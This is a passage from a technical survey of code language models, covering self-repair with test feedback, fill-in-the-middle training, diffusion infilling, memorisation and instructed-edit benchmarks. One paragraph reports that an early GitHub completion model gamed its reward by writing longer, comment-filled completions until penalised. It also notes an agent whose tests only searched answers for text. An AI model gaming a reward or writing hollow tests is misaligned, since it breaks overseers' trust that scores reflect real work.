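Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the value of feedback from the value of another attempt, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. He tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models, on 378 MBPP problems with extra tests. After a failure, the model either started afresh or received its failed program with one of three additions: a bare notice that it was wrong, the actual test output, or the output with an instruction to diagnose the fault first. These are the shares solved within eight retries:

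| Model size (parameters) | Fresh samples | Bare notice | Test output | Output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, repair with test output scored 12.2 points higher than no retries but 6.1 points lower than fresh samples. At every model size, giving the model the test output did not help measurably more than just telling it that its code had failed. At 7 billion parameters, the differences between repair and fresh samples are too small to be significant.

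Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, meaning the model sticks too closely to its failed program. After seeing that program, models wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. Anchoring did less harm as the first attempts improved, perhaps because a better first attempt is a better starting point.

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested larger models and got results more favourable to repair. With up to five attempts on HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the problems by repair and 90.9% by fresh sampling, a difference of four problems. Llama 4 Scout also did better with repair (89.6% against 86.0%), and Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% both ways. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with fresh sampling (79.9% against 76.8%). Repair used a temperature of 0 and fresh sampling used 0.8, so feedback may not account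 for the whole difference.

For the 70B model, Arimbur also reports that repair used fewer tokens than fresh sampling, 112,000 compared with 231,000. But repair stopped once a program passed, while the fresh-sampling figure covers five samples for every problem. One round of fresh samples used about 46,000 tokens and solved about 83% of the problems. If fresh sampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have used roughly 78,000 tokens, assuming the remaining problems needed programs of average length. When Verma let both methods stop early, fresh sampling used fewer tokens at every model size.

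Repair success also depends on the kind of error, as it did with the planted bugs in DebugBench. In Arimbur's tests, models eventually repaired about 77% of failures caused by undefined names and only about 45% of those where the program ran but gave the wrong answer.

A successful repair may also keep little of the original program. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which measures whether models change only the faulty code, found that extra attempts and test feedback raised pass rates mainly because models rewrote more of the program. This hardly matters for a function the model has just written, but it would be a nuisance in a developer's existing file.

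### When to stop

The first repairs bring most of the benefit. In Arimbur's experiments, the first two rounds produced 76–95% of the gain from four rounds. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) found that the benefit fell roughly exponentially. It was almost gone by the third attempt for a version of GPT-4 but lasted through the fifth for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. *S** (2025) also found a plateau after two or three rounds. Two rounds of test feedback raised the score of QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, only from 72.6% to 74.2%.

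Gains shrink over successive fresh samples as well as over successive repairs, so the decline alone doesn't show that models get stuck on their own mistakes. In the case above, where a model solves half the problems with probability 0.6 and never solves the rest, successive fresh samples add 30, 12, 4.8 and 1.9 percentage points. This is an exact exponential decline without any feedback, and it happens because the easier problems are solved first. To show that repair in particular has stopped working, a study has to compare a late repair with a fresh sample on the same unsolved problems.

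### Repair without an outside signal

With reliable tests, the loop leaves correct programs alone. A model that has to judge its own work can also break them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, express the change in the success rate as

Δ = (1 − p)r − pd,

where p is the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and d the share of correct answers that it spoils. Suppose that 76% of first answers are correct and revision fixes 10% of the rest. That adds 2.4 points, but spoiling just 3.2% of the correct answers would cancel the gain. Better models therefore have more to lose from unnecessary revision.

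Yang, Li and colleagues tested self-repair on 100 competitive programming problems. Models could already run their programs on the examples in the problem statement before submitting a first answer. For revision, the model then criticised its answer and either approved or rewrote it. With revision, Qwen3-Next still solved 76% of the problems, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash slipped from 99% to 98%. Writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the examples raised Qwen3-Next to 82% and improved three other models by 4 to 15 percentage points. For Qwen3-Next, this cost 3.8 cents per problem, compared with 2.5 cents for revision.

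Tests written by the model can partly replace outside ones. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that faulty self-written tests can mislead the model on basic tasks, as Shinn and colleagues had found on MBPP. Giving the model the values of variables as the program ran worked better than giving it only the final test results. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains a model to predict what its program would print, then to use that prediction to repair the program. The training starts with real outputs because the early predictions are too unreliable to learn from.

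### Does it help to run the code or step through it?

Current agents may need less feedback than they collect. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 200 SWE-bench tasks, with and without the ability to run the project's code. When the agents couldn't run code, the share of tasks they solved fell by only 1.25 percentage points on average, a difference that could easily be chance, and Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens. When they could, between 81% and 100% of their failed patches had passed the checks they chose to run, so the agents had no failure to repair. The tasks come from old public benchmarks, so some of the agents' success without running code may come from memory.

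A debugger gives more detailed feedback than a test. It pauses a running program so that the user can inspect its variables and move forward line by line. *debug-gym* (2025) gave language models access to pdb, Python's standard debugger, and found that even the strongest made only limited use of it. The paper suggests that the training data contained too few examples of people debugging step by step. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these experiments access to pdb lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but raised those of reasoning models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

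Magnuson and colleagues replaced the agent's command line with the Python debugger pdb and kept everything else as similar as they could. The success rate fell from 56.7% to 40.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 56.7% to 49.6% for Nemotron-3-Ultra. In single runs, the debugger seemed to solve some tasks the command line couldn't, but much of this difference disappeared over repeated runs. For both models, two command-line runs solved more tasks than one run with each tool. Giving the agent both tools didn't help.

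Stronger models may gain little from a debugger, at least on short programs. Daxerer and colleagues planted 610 single-line faults in solutions to programming puzzles and asked three current models to name the faulty line. Reading the code alone, the models found 98.2–99.9% of the faults, and 96.7–99.9% on versions rewritten to look unfamiliar. Encouraging them to use a debugger and run test scripts added up to 2.1 points on the rewritten versions, but used 15 to 27 times as many tokens. When the tools were optional, the models mostly ran the program instead of stepping through it, and still got most of the improvement. These programs were short and came with precise descriptions, so a debugger may still be worth the extra tokens in large projects, where faults can depend on a long chain of events.

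### Training models to use feedback

Developers can also train a model to repair code instead of only prompting it. *RLEF* (2024) used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. The model had several attempts at each competitive programming problem and received error messages and test results between attempts. It earned the reward only if its final program passed a separate set of tests. After training, models used feedback effectively over several attempts. *MURPHY* (2025) applied a related method to Qwen3-4B, a small model, and gained a little over 4 points on medium and hard problems by the fifth round.

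Rewarding only the final program can make a model's first attempts worse. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p, and one repair fixes a failed attempt with probability q, the overall chance of success is p + (1 − p)q. Training can raise it by improving either p or q. If p falls from 0.3 to 0.2 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the chance of success rises from 0.51 to 0.52, so the model gets slightly more reward even though it needs a repair more often.

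*MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, addresses this problem by basing the reward mainly on the first attempt and using later repairs as a supplement. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes another approach, in which developers add a final turn to the record of a successful repair. That turn answers the original request directly with the corrected code, so the model learns from the repair how to write the program correctly the first time.

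## How does a model learn to fill a gap in code, and where does that fall short?

An ordinary left-to-right model can't use the code that comes after a gap. Given only the line `def last_n(items, n):`, it will probably write a `return` line, even if the code after the gap already contains one.

Most code models now learn to fill gaps through a change to their training data, with no change to the model's design. The method takes little extra compute, but it teaches only the narrow skill of inserting text at a place that someone else has chosen.

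### Rearranging a file

Bavarian and colleagues prepare a training file in four steps:

1. They pick two positions at random and cut the file there into a prefix, a middle and a suffix.
2. They move the middle to the end.
3. They add markers, special tokens that show where each piece begins, and a final one that shows the middle is complete.
4. They train the model on the result in the usual way, from left to right.

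By the time the model reaches the middle, it has already passed through the prefix and the suffix, so it can learn to use both. Take the corrected version of `last_n`, and suppose that the cuts fall just before and just after the guard. In prefix-suffix-middle order (PSM), the model trains on this text:

```
(prefix marker)
def last_n(items, n):
(suffix marker)
    return items[-n:]
(middle marker)
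    if n == 0:
        return []
(end marker)
```

To use the trained model, an editor sends everything up to and including the middle marker. The model writes until it produces the end marker, and the editor puts the new text into the gap.

The other common arrangement is suffix-prefix-middle order (SPM):

```
(prefix marker)
(suffix marker)
    return items[-n:]
(middle marker)
def last_n(items, n):
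    if n == 0:
        return []
(end marker)
```

In this layout, the prefix comes after the middle marker. Bavarian and colleagues chose it because it matches a prefix-suffix-middle (PSM) example with an empty prefix. Random cuts sometimes produce such examples, so training on one order helps with the other.

The main reason to use SPM is speed. A model can store its intermediate results for text it has already processed and reuse them as long as nothing earlier in the prompt changes. When a developer types at the cursor, the prefix grows. In PSM order the suffix comes after the prefix, so each keystroke invalidates the stored results for the suffix. SPM order puts the suffix first, so its results stay valid.

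### InCoder and the first infilling tests

A few months earlier, Fried, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2022) had trained InCoder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, in a similar way. They replaced one or more stretches of each file with markers and moved the missing text to the end. About half of the files had only one gap, but some had several, so InCoder could also fill related gaps together, such as a function body and the import statement it needs.

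Fried and colleagues also built two benchmarks from the 164 reference solutions in HumanEval. Single-line infilling blanks out each line of a function in turn, while multi-line infilling blanks out every possible run of consecutive lines. A completion passes if the whole function passes its unit tests. A function with N lines yields N single-line tasks but N(N + 1)/2 multi-line tasks, so long functions dominate the multi-line score. For example, a 5-line function contributes 15 multi-line tasks and a 20-line function contributes 210. There are 1,033 single-line and 5,815 multi-line tasks in all.

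InCoder can also write from left to right, which allowed a comparison within one model:

| How InCoder filled the gap | Single-line | Multi-line |
|---|---|---|
| Using only the code before the gap | 48.2% | 24.9% |
| Writing ten candidates that way, then choosing the one that best fits the whole function | 54.9% | 28.2% |
| Infilling, with the code on both sides | 69.0% | 38.6% |

Fried and colleagues cut the left-to-right methods' output to the correct number of lines, which, if anything, favours those methods in the comparison. The advantage of infilling grew with the amount of code after the gap.

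Of the multi-line completions, 38.6% passed the tests but only 20.6% matched the original code exactly, so almost half of the successful completions differed from the original text.

### Where to cut

A developer's cursor can be in the middle of a word, which causes trouble because a model reads tokens, not letters. The word `return` is usually a single token. If a developer types `ret` and pauses, the model has to continue with `urn`, a sequence of tokens that rarely appears in ordinary code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* gives an example in which a model completed a half-typed variable name as `dataet` instead of `dataset`.

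The remedy is to cut each training file while it is still a string of characters, and only then turn the pieces into tokens. Some of the cuts then fall inside words, and the model gets practice at joining the halves. To test this, Bavarian and colleagues added 1,640 "random span" tasks to the HumanEval infilling tests, with gaps that can start and end at any character. They then trained three models with 411 million parameters, which differed only in where the cuts could fall:

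| Cuts in training | Single-line | Multi-line | Random span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between lines | 58.6% | 26.9% | 1.5% |
| Between tokens | 54.8% | 24.2% | 10.2% |
| Between any two characters | 55.7% | 25.0% | 32.1% |

Models trained on code cut between lines did slightly better on tests that blank out whole lines, but failed almost completely on the others. A benchmark with only whole-line gaps would not have revealed this weakness.

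InCoder's training cut code between tokens. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), which describes a completion system at Meta based on InCoder, identifies this as a limitation and changes the training method. The formats don't specify how to divide a limited prompt between the code before the cursor and the code after it. In the paper's experiments, the best split was 70% before and 30% after.

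The order of the pieces matters in training too. Bavarian and colleagues trained one model only in SPM order, and it filled 58.6% of single-line gaps when prompted in that order but 2.3% when prompted in PSM order. A model trained on an equal mixture of the two orders reached about 62% in both.

### Does the new skill cost anything?

Bavarian and colleagues found that FIM training didn't make their models worse at ordinary generation, even though the models saw fewer files in their natural order. At each of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained one model on ordinary Python files and another with half of the files rearranged, for 100 billion tokens each. The two models at each size predicted ordinary code equally well and had matching scores on HumanEval. A parallel set of models trained on natural language gave the same result. The researchers called this the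 "FIM-for-free" property.

Learning to fill gaps need not weaken a model's ordinary left-to-right generation, possibly because a rearranged file still consists of three stretches of ordinary text, which the model predicts from left to right. This explanation depends on training the model to predict all three. Training it on the middle alone would waste the prefix and suffix, and preliminary experiments suggested that left-to-right generation would then suffer.

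The share of files that developers rearrange is called the FIM rate. Bavarian and colleagues tried rates from 0 to 100% with models of 844 million parameters. Ordinary prediction got worse only at 100%, while the share of gaps filled correctly kept rising until the FIM rate reached 90%. This improvement barely showed in the model's average prediction error, the usual measure of training progress. The team had relied on that measure when they chose a rate of 50% for their main models, and by the time they had the infilling results, retraining was too expensive.

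Teaching a model to infill after its original training takes a lot of extra training. Bavarian and colleagues took a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had trained for 100 billion tokens without fill-in-the-middle and tried 16 ways of training it further. Only the most aggressive caught up with a model trained to infill from the start, and it needed another 50 billion tokens. They suspect that the model's patterns of attention to earlier text had become hard to change during the original training.

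Later teams have found that learning to fill gaps can lower a model's scores on ordinary code generation, even when training includes it from the start. Nijkamp, Hayashi and colleagues (2023), in *CodeGen2*, followed the same recipe with a 1-billion-parameter model and lost about 1 percentage point on HumanEval, or fewer than two of its 164 problems. Gong, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code*, found a larger loss at a FIM rate of 70%. Their 1-billion-parameter model solved 11.6% of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, compared with 15.9% for a model trained only from left to right, a gap of 7 problems. On MBPP+, the corresponding version of MBPP, the score fell from 34.5% to 31.5%, or 11 problems. Gong and colleagues also note that the teams behind the code models StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder used rates of at most 50%, and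 that the DeepSeek-Coder team reported a significant drop at higher rates.

The original result is based on many more models than either later result, but all of its code models were trained only on Python, and on a fifth as many tokens as the small models of Gong and colleagues. The evidence suggests that a rate of about 50% does almost no harm. Above that, the harm seems to depend on the training set-up.

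### What the model memorises

FIM training also changes how a model memorises its training data, which matters because the data can include private information and other people's code. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) tested whether a model memorises a passage more or less readily when it receives the passage in many different arrangements. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same text, mostly from the web, with excerpts from old books that appeared between 1 and 128 times. One model received everything in left-to-right order, while the other received all the book excerpts in FIM order, with new cuts each time an excerpt was repeated.

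They then gave each model 100 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 32 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. Out of about 337,000 passages, the left-to-right model had memorised 3,279 and the FIM model 2,230. But as excerpts were repeated more often, the left-to-right model's memorisation rate levelled off, while the FIM model's kept rising roughly linearly and was higher at 128 repetitions.

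The FIM model recovered short or approximate fragments more often, while the left-to-right model was better at recovering long exact passages. This is likely because repeated left-to-right reading reinforces the same continuation every time, whereas cutting the text in new places spreads the model's memory over many partial reconstructions.

In tests with fill-in-the-middle prompts, replacing the text before the gap with unrelated text almost eliminated memorised answers, while replacing the text after the gap reduced them less. Even a model trained on both sides still depends mainly on the text before the gap. These tests used books, and code may behave differently because so much of it is boilerplate.

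### Cutting along the syntax

A random cut might start halfway through one expression and end halfway through another, leaving a gap that a developer would rarely ask a model to fill. Gong and colleagues therefore cut along the syntax tree, which represents a program as nested parts, with functions containing statements and statements containing expressions. In `last_n`, the missing piece could be the whole `if` statement or just the condition `n == 0`, but not `== 0: ret`.

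AST-FIM selects gaps in two ways, using each half the time. One picks a single part of the code's syntax tree, with larger parts more likely. The other picks a random stretch of characters, then finds the run of neighbouring parts, such as two adjacent statements, that best overlaps it. A standard parser provides the trees, so the method needs no special rules for each programming language. One FIM example in ten still uses random cuts.

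The main test was SAFIM, an earlier benchmark by the same four researchers. It also blanks out complete syntactic units: 8,731 blocks from algorithms, 8,629 control-flow expressions (such as the condition of a loop) and 310 calls to library functions. The three models in this table had 1 billion parameters and trained on the same data:

| Training | HumanEval+ (ordinary generation) | SAFIM: algorithm blocks | SAFIM: control flow | SAFIM: library calls |
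|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right only | 15.9% | 26.5% | 31.0% | 48.1% |
| Random cuts | 11.6% | 28.2% | 36.1% | 56.1% |
| Mostly syntactic cuts | 15.9% | 33.5% | 41.2% | 60.3% |

With syntactic cuts, the loss in ordinary generation disappeared at the same FIM rate of 70%. This suggests that incoherent fragments caused the loss, not the reordering. At 8 billion parameters, syntactic cuts again beat random ones, by 5 to 7 points on SAFIM and by 5.5 points on HumanEval+.

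SAFIM overstates the method's benefit, however, because its gaps have the same shape as the training gaps. Gong and colleagues also built Real-FIM-Eval from about 31,800 changes that developers made to popular GitHub projects in early 2025. It measures how much probability a model gives to the code the developer wrote. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on syntactic cuts still did better than the one trained on random cuts, but its uncertainty per character was only about 4% lower. On random spans it did slightly worse, and it would have failed at them if one in ten of its training examples had not been cut at random. A programmer's cursor can be in the middle of a word, which is not a boundary in the syntax tree, so a completion model needs training on both kinds of cut.

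### Filling a gap without reordering

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order rather than from left to right, usually beginning with those it can predict most confidently. To fill a gap in code, software puts the blanks between the prefix and the suffix. The model can use the code on both sides at each step, so the file doesn't need to be rearranged.

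The difficulty is that someone has to decide how many blanks to provide. With too few, the model has no room for the answer. With too many, it adds code that doesn't belong there. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DreamOn*, measured the effect on DreamCoder-7B, an existing diffusion model, and then trained it to adjust the number itself. These are its scores on single-line infilling:

| Blanks at the start | DreamCoder-7B | With DreamOn |
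|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.9% | 88.7% |
| 16 | 72.6% | 91.0% |
| 64 | 55.5% | 92.1% |
| Exactly the right number | 93.3% | 91.6% |

DreamOn adds two symbols that the model can write in a blank. "Expand" turns that blank into two, and "delete" removes it. To teach the model to use them, Wu and colleagues merged some neighbouring blanks into one during training and added extra blanks at the end of the gap. The training took about five hours on eight graphics processors. Removing either symbol lowered the model's score, to 37.8% without "delete" when it started with 64 blanks and to 25.1% without "expand" when it started with four.

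Longer gaps remain harder to fill. On multi-line infilling, DreamOn reached 63.8% when starting with 64 blanks but only 50.2% when starting with four, because it can add just one blank at a time.

A diffusion model may not need training on infilling. Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps*, trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters only to continue a given beginning. When they held the code on both sides of a gap constant, the model scored 37.9 on the HumanEval infilling tests, compared with 32.5 for another small diffusion model. By contrast, the left-to-right model that Bavarian and colleagues trained without fill-in-the-middle examples started from zero on random spans.

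### Knowing when to stop

A left-to-right model has to stop at the right place when it fills a gap, though it doesn't have to choose the number of blanks. Software can often repair an overlong answer at the end of a file by trimming it, but trimming doesn't help in a gap because the remaining code still has to lead into the suffix.

Bavarian and colleagues found that models often miss the stopping point even in simple cases. One reason is that many longer answers are also valid, and they take up some of the probability that would otherwise go to the end marker. Sampling is also random, so if the end marker has a probability of 0.7 at the right moment, the model will write something else and carry on 30% of the time. Bavarian and colleagues recommend drawing several samples and preferring those that reach the end marker. In this example, five independent samples would all miss it only 0.2%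 of the time (0.3⁵), but drawing them would take up to five times as much computation.

A model that has missed the end may write its own conclusion and ignore the suffix, or copy the suffix and then repeat itself indefinitely. In `last_n`, a copied suffix would look like this:

```python
def last_n(items, n):
    if n == 0:
        return []
    return items[-n:]
    return items[-n:]
```

Python never reaches the last line, so the function passes every test the correct version passes. The developer still has to notice the extra line and delete it.

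If the missing piece has a clear grammatical form, a parser can find where it ends. *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* (2023) used InCoder to add type annotations, which state what kind of value a variable holds. InCoder often continued past the annotation, and in one case added a new parameter to the function. The software checked the text as InCoder generated it and kept the first part if it was a valid type. This wouldn't work for the guard in `last_n`, since one complete statement can always be followed by another.

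The stopping rule can also affect benchmark scores. Nijkamp and colleagues retested InCoder, ending each answer only where the model produced its end marker. It scored 66.7% on single-line and 34.6% on multi-line infilling, compared with 69.0% and 38.6% in the original paper by Fried and colleagues. Nijkamp and colleagues attribute the difference to extra stopping rules in the original evaluation. But the original paper also describes using the end marker, so something else in the set-up may have contributed.

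### Why GitHub trained its own completion model

General chat models can write good code on request, but GitHub found that in completion they tend to insert text at the wrong position, repeat the code before the cursor and overwrite the code after it. Repeating the prefix can do more damage than copying the suffix. For example, Python can't run the file if the middle begins with a second `def last_n(items, n):` line.

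GitHub therefore trained a specialised model for Copilot's completions in three stages. It first trained the model on code from nearly 10 million repositories in more than 600 programming languages. It then trained it on artificial completion tasks, including insertions in the middle of a line and blocks of several lines that had to leave the suffix intact. Finally, GitHub used reinforcement learning to reward completions that were valid, relevant and helpful. An early version learned to collect more reward by writing longer completions full of comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary comments.

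The finished model outscored a small general-purpose OpenAI model on the HumanEval infilling tests. In everyday use, developers accepted and kept 20% more characters of suggested code after the update, and suggestions arrived with 35% less delay. GitHub doesn't report how much each stage of training contributed to these gains.

### How well do models fill gaps?

Single-line infilling is now too easy to distinguish the better models, but models can still improve at multi-line infilling. The first three rows below are results from 2022, and the rest are from tests that Wu and colleagues published in 2026, with somewhat different settings.

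| Model | Single-line | Multi-line |
|---|---|---|
| InCoder, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.0% | 38.6% |
| Bavarian and colleagues' model, 6.9 billion, FIM rate of 90% | 75.1% | 44.1% |
| code-davinci-002, from OpenAI | 91.6% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 73.0% | 45.7% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 89.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 92.6% | 58.7% |
| DreamCoder-7B with DreamOn | 92.1% | 63.8% |

The highest multi-line score belongs to code-davinci-002, a 2022 model that was probably much larger than those in the 2026 comparison. That comparison covers only small open models, which are popular for completion because they respond quickly. The table therefore doesn't show that progress stopped, or how the largest models of late 2026 would score.

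The small models rank differently on SAFIM. In the comparison by Gong and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had the best result on control-flow gaps, filling 65.8% of them, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B filled 59.2%. The 8-billion-parameter AST-FIM model led on algorithm blocks (57.0%) and library calls (74.5%). How well a model completes whole lines is therefore a poor predictor of how well it completes conditions and loops.

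### What a gap leaves out

Even a model that filled every gap perfectly would depend on someone else to put the gap in the right place. If the gap is before the `return` line of `last_n`, the model can insert the guard but can't make the one-line repair. That repair needs a gap at the end of the line, where the model only has to insert ` if n else []`.

Many changes, such as renaming a variable or removing a faulty condition, require deleting existing code. In Real-FIM-Eval, 44% of changes replaced existing code, and the benchmark has no category for pure deletions. For the replacements, Gong and colleagues had to mark the old code in the prompt and ask for a new version, which turns the task from filling a gap into rewriting a region.

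Developers often tell the model what should go in the gap by writing a comment above the cursor, such as "filter out negative numbers". A model trained only with FIM treats the comment as part of the surrounding code, where many comments are out of date or irrelevant.

In *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) put the instruction in its own section of the prompt, with its own marker. The developer writes it as a comment that starts with `#!`, and the editor moves it into that section. In the notation P(c′ | c, I, L, F, H), the model receives a written request (I) as well as a location (L). They extended the FIM format instead of replacing it because ordinary instruction tuning tends to damage a model's infilling.

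For training data, they took about 123,000 code samples, removed one to three lines from each and had GPT-4.1 describe the missing lines in a sentence. They then trained two existing models further and tested them on single lines from HumanEval, without the docstrings, and on gaps in real projects:

| Model and test | Original model, no instruction | Original model, instruction as a comment | New model, instruction in its own section |
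|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, HumanEval lines | 68.6% | 84.6% | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval lines | 76.0% | 91.0% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, real projects | 7.4% | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, real projects | 10.2% | 18.4% | 20.3% |

On the HumanEval lines, most of the improvement came from including an instruction. Putting it in a plain comment added 15 or 16 points, and using the new format added another 5 to 9. On real projects, DeepSeek-Coder gained more from the new format than from the comment, but Qwen2.5-Coder completed only five more of the 256 tasks with the new format than with the comment.

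Putting instructions in a separate section seems to matter. When Sun and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder on the same instructions written as ordinary comments, its HumanEval score fell to 79.0%, below that of the original model. The position of the instruction also matters, since putting it before the prefix reduced Qwen2.5-Coder's score to 78.2%. With the recommended positions, neither model became worse at filling gaps without an instruction.

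GPT-4.1 also drafted the instructions in these tests, and they may be clearer than what a developer would write before the code exists. For a more realistic test, Sun and colleagues collected 100 "TODO" and "FIXME" notes that developers had later replaced with code. With the new format, the similarity of the model's code to the developer's, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 43.7 to 49.5 for DeepSeek-Coder and from 45.1 to 52.9 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Another language model rated how well the code did the same job on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rating rose from 2.43 to 2.60 for DeepSeek-Coder and from 2.39 to 2.79 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Many of the completions still fell well short of what the developer had written.

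In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the instructions to contradict the surrounding code. The original DeepSeek-Coder followed 54.4% of them, and the new version followed 80.9%. Following instructions more often is useful when the developer means what the instruction says, but it also makes a careless instruction more harmful. The model can still only insert text at the cursor, so it could follow "return an empty list when n is 0" but not "rename `items` to `values`".

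## How well do models carry out a written edit instruction?

A model that follows a written request can change any part of the code, rather than only filling a gap. Models do better when the request is detailed and when they have been trained on records of real edits. Many tests check that the requested change is present but hardly check the rest of the code, so the scores should be interpreted with some care.

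Users often ask models to change existing code. Cassano and colleagues searched a public collection of chatbot conversations and found 4,188 that contained code. In about a fifth of them, the user asked for this kind of edit.

### One edit, two instructions

Eight experienced Python programmers wrote CanItEdit's 105 problems by hand. Each problem has the old code, the intended new code, a hidden test suite and two instructions for the same edit. The "descriptive" instruction averages 82 tokens and gives the details, as a careful user or another model's plan might. The "lazy" one averages 36 tokens and is closer to what people usually type. The tests must fail on the old code, pass on the new code and run every line of the new code.

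The old code averages 42 lines, and the problems are split evenly among fixing errors, improving existing features and meeting new requirements. One problem starts with a class for C4, the group of rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. The lazy instruction is "Edit the C4 class and its methods to represent the C8 group instead". To follow it, the model has to know that C8 contains the rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, whereas the descriptive instruction lists all eight angles. The code has to change in several places, so a model that fills a single gap would struggle with this problem.

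Another problem is to write a tic-tac-toe strategy that beats an existing one. Many strategies would work, so the tests run the game and check which strategy wins.

Cassano and colleagues drew 20 answers per problem. These are some of their results for models available in 2023 and early 2024, as pass@1:

| Model | Descriptive instructions | Lazy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 52.0% |
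| DeepSeekCoder-Instruct, 33 billion parameters | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 48.1% | 42.7% |
| StarCoder, 15 billion | 37.1% | 27.6% |
| CodeLlama-Instruct, 34 billion | 30.6% | 24.2% |

The code and tests are the same for descriptive and lazy instructions, so the gap comes from the wording. The gap was 11 points for GPT-4 and averaged about 9 points across all the models. More attempts closed little of it. With a hundred attempts per problem, GPT-4 solved 80.0% with descriptive instructions and 71.4% with lazy ones, a difference of nine problems.

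Some of the missing details may be hard to guess. In one problem, the descriptive instruction specifies a `ValueError` for a message of unknown type, while the lazy one mentions only an exception. A model could follow the lazy instruction perfectly and still raise a different kind of exception.

### Training on commits

StarCoder followed edit instructions better than a CodeLlama model twice its size, even though CodeLlama models are better at writing new code. StarCoder's training data included GitHub commits. Each commit contains the old code, the new code and a message about the change, much like an edit instruction paired with its answer.

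Cassano and colleagues trained their own model, EditCoder, on Python commits. They took commits from CommitPackFT, a dataset the OctoPack team drew from a 2016 snapshot of GitHub, and added changes from more recent commits. They kept those whose message started with an imperative verb such as "add" or "fix", since these read like instructions. They discarded changes if the old or new code was empty, the two were identical, or Python couldn't parse the new code. They also dropped changes whose new code contained "TODO", "FIXME" or "BUG", which suggest unfinished work. Roughly 46,000 examples remained from about 56,000 older commits and 417,000 newer file changes.

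The model learned to predict only the new code, because the developer always supplies the old code and the instruction. The team started from DeepSeekCoder-Base, a model trained only to continue text, and compared several sets of commits on the version with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Training after the base model | Tokens | Descriptive | Lazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.6% | 27.8% |
| 25,000 recent commits, unfiltered | 62 million | 42.6% | 35.1% |
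| Recent commits, filtered | 62 million | 46.6% | 37.2% |
| Older commits, filtered | 12 million | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| Both filtered sets (EditCoder) | 74 million | 48.3% | 39.3% |

Commits of any kind produced most of the gain, and filtering them added another four points on descriptive instructions. The older commits had a fifth as many tokens as the recent ones but did about as well, so the amount of text mattered little at this scale.

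Part of EditCoder's improvement probably isn't specific to editing. DeepSeek's own instruct model of the same size, which was trained to follow requests in general, scored 41.0% on descriptive instructions, a gain over the base model about half as large as EditCoder's. Surprisingly, EditCoder improved more on descriptive instructions than on lazy ones, even though the commit messages it was trained on average only 10 to 23 tokens.

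The same training raised the 33-billion-parameter model from 47.7% to 55.9% on descriptive instructions, ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo but still behind GPT-4.

An earlier project, InstructCoder (2023), also trained a model specifically for instructed editing. Its evaluation relied on labels from GPT-4 and people, which Cassano and colleagues thought would make the results hard to reproduce or compare. The same project produced EditEval, a benchmark of 194 short Python problems. Its programs are on average about a fifth as long as CanItEdit's, according to Chi and colleagues. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) tests models on both EditEval and CanItEdit, and uses InstructCoder as one of its training datasets.

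### Requests from a real editor

Even the lazy instructions in CanItEdit are complete sentences, written by people who knew what the tests would check. For EDIT-Bench, Chi and colleagues collected requests from developers at work. They built a VS Code extension in which a user highlights code, types a request and chooses between two models' answers. Participants got free access to the models in return.

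The 458 users accepted 2,672 edits, about 1,700 of them in Python or JavaScript. The team removed near-duplicates, trivial requests and purely stylistic ones, which left around 470. Five experienced programmers then wrote tests wherever they could, and a second member of the team reviewed each set. The team had first tried using a coding agent to write the tests, but its tests often just searched the answer for particular pieces of text.

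The paper reports 540 problems, made up of 108 problems that each appear in five natural languages (English, Russian, Chinese, Polish and Spanish), with GPT-4o as the translator. The abstract of the version presented at the ICLR conference (*EditBench*, 2026) gives 545, which would be 109 in each language. Either way, there are only about a hundred different edits.

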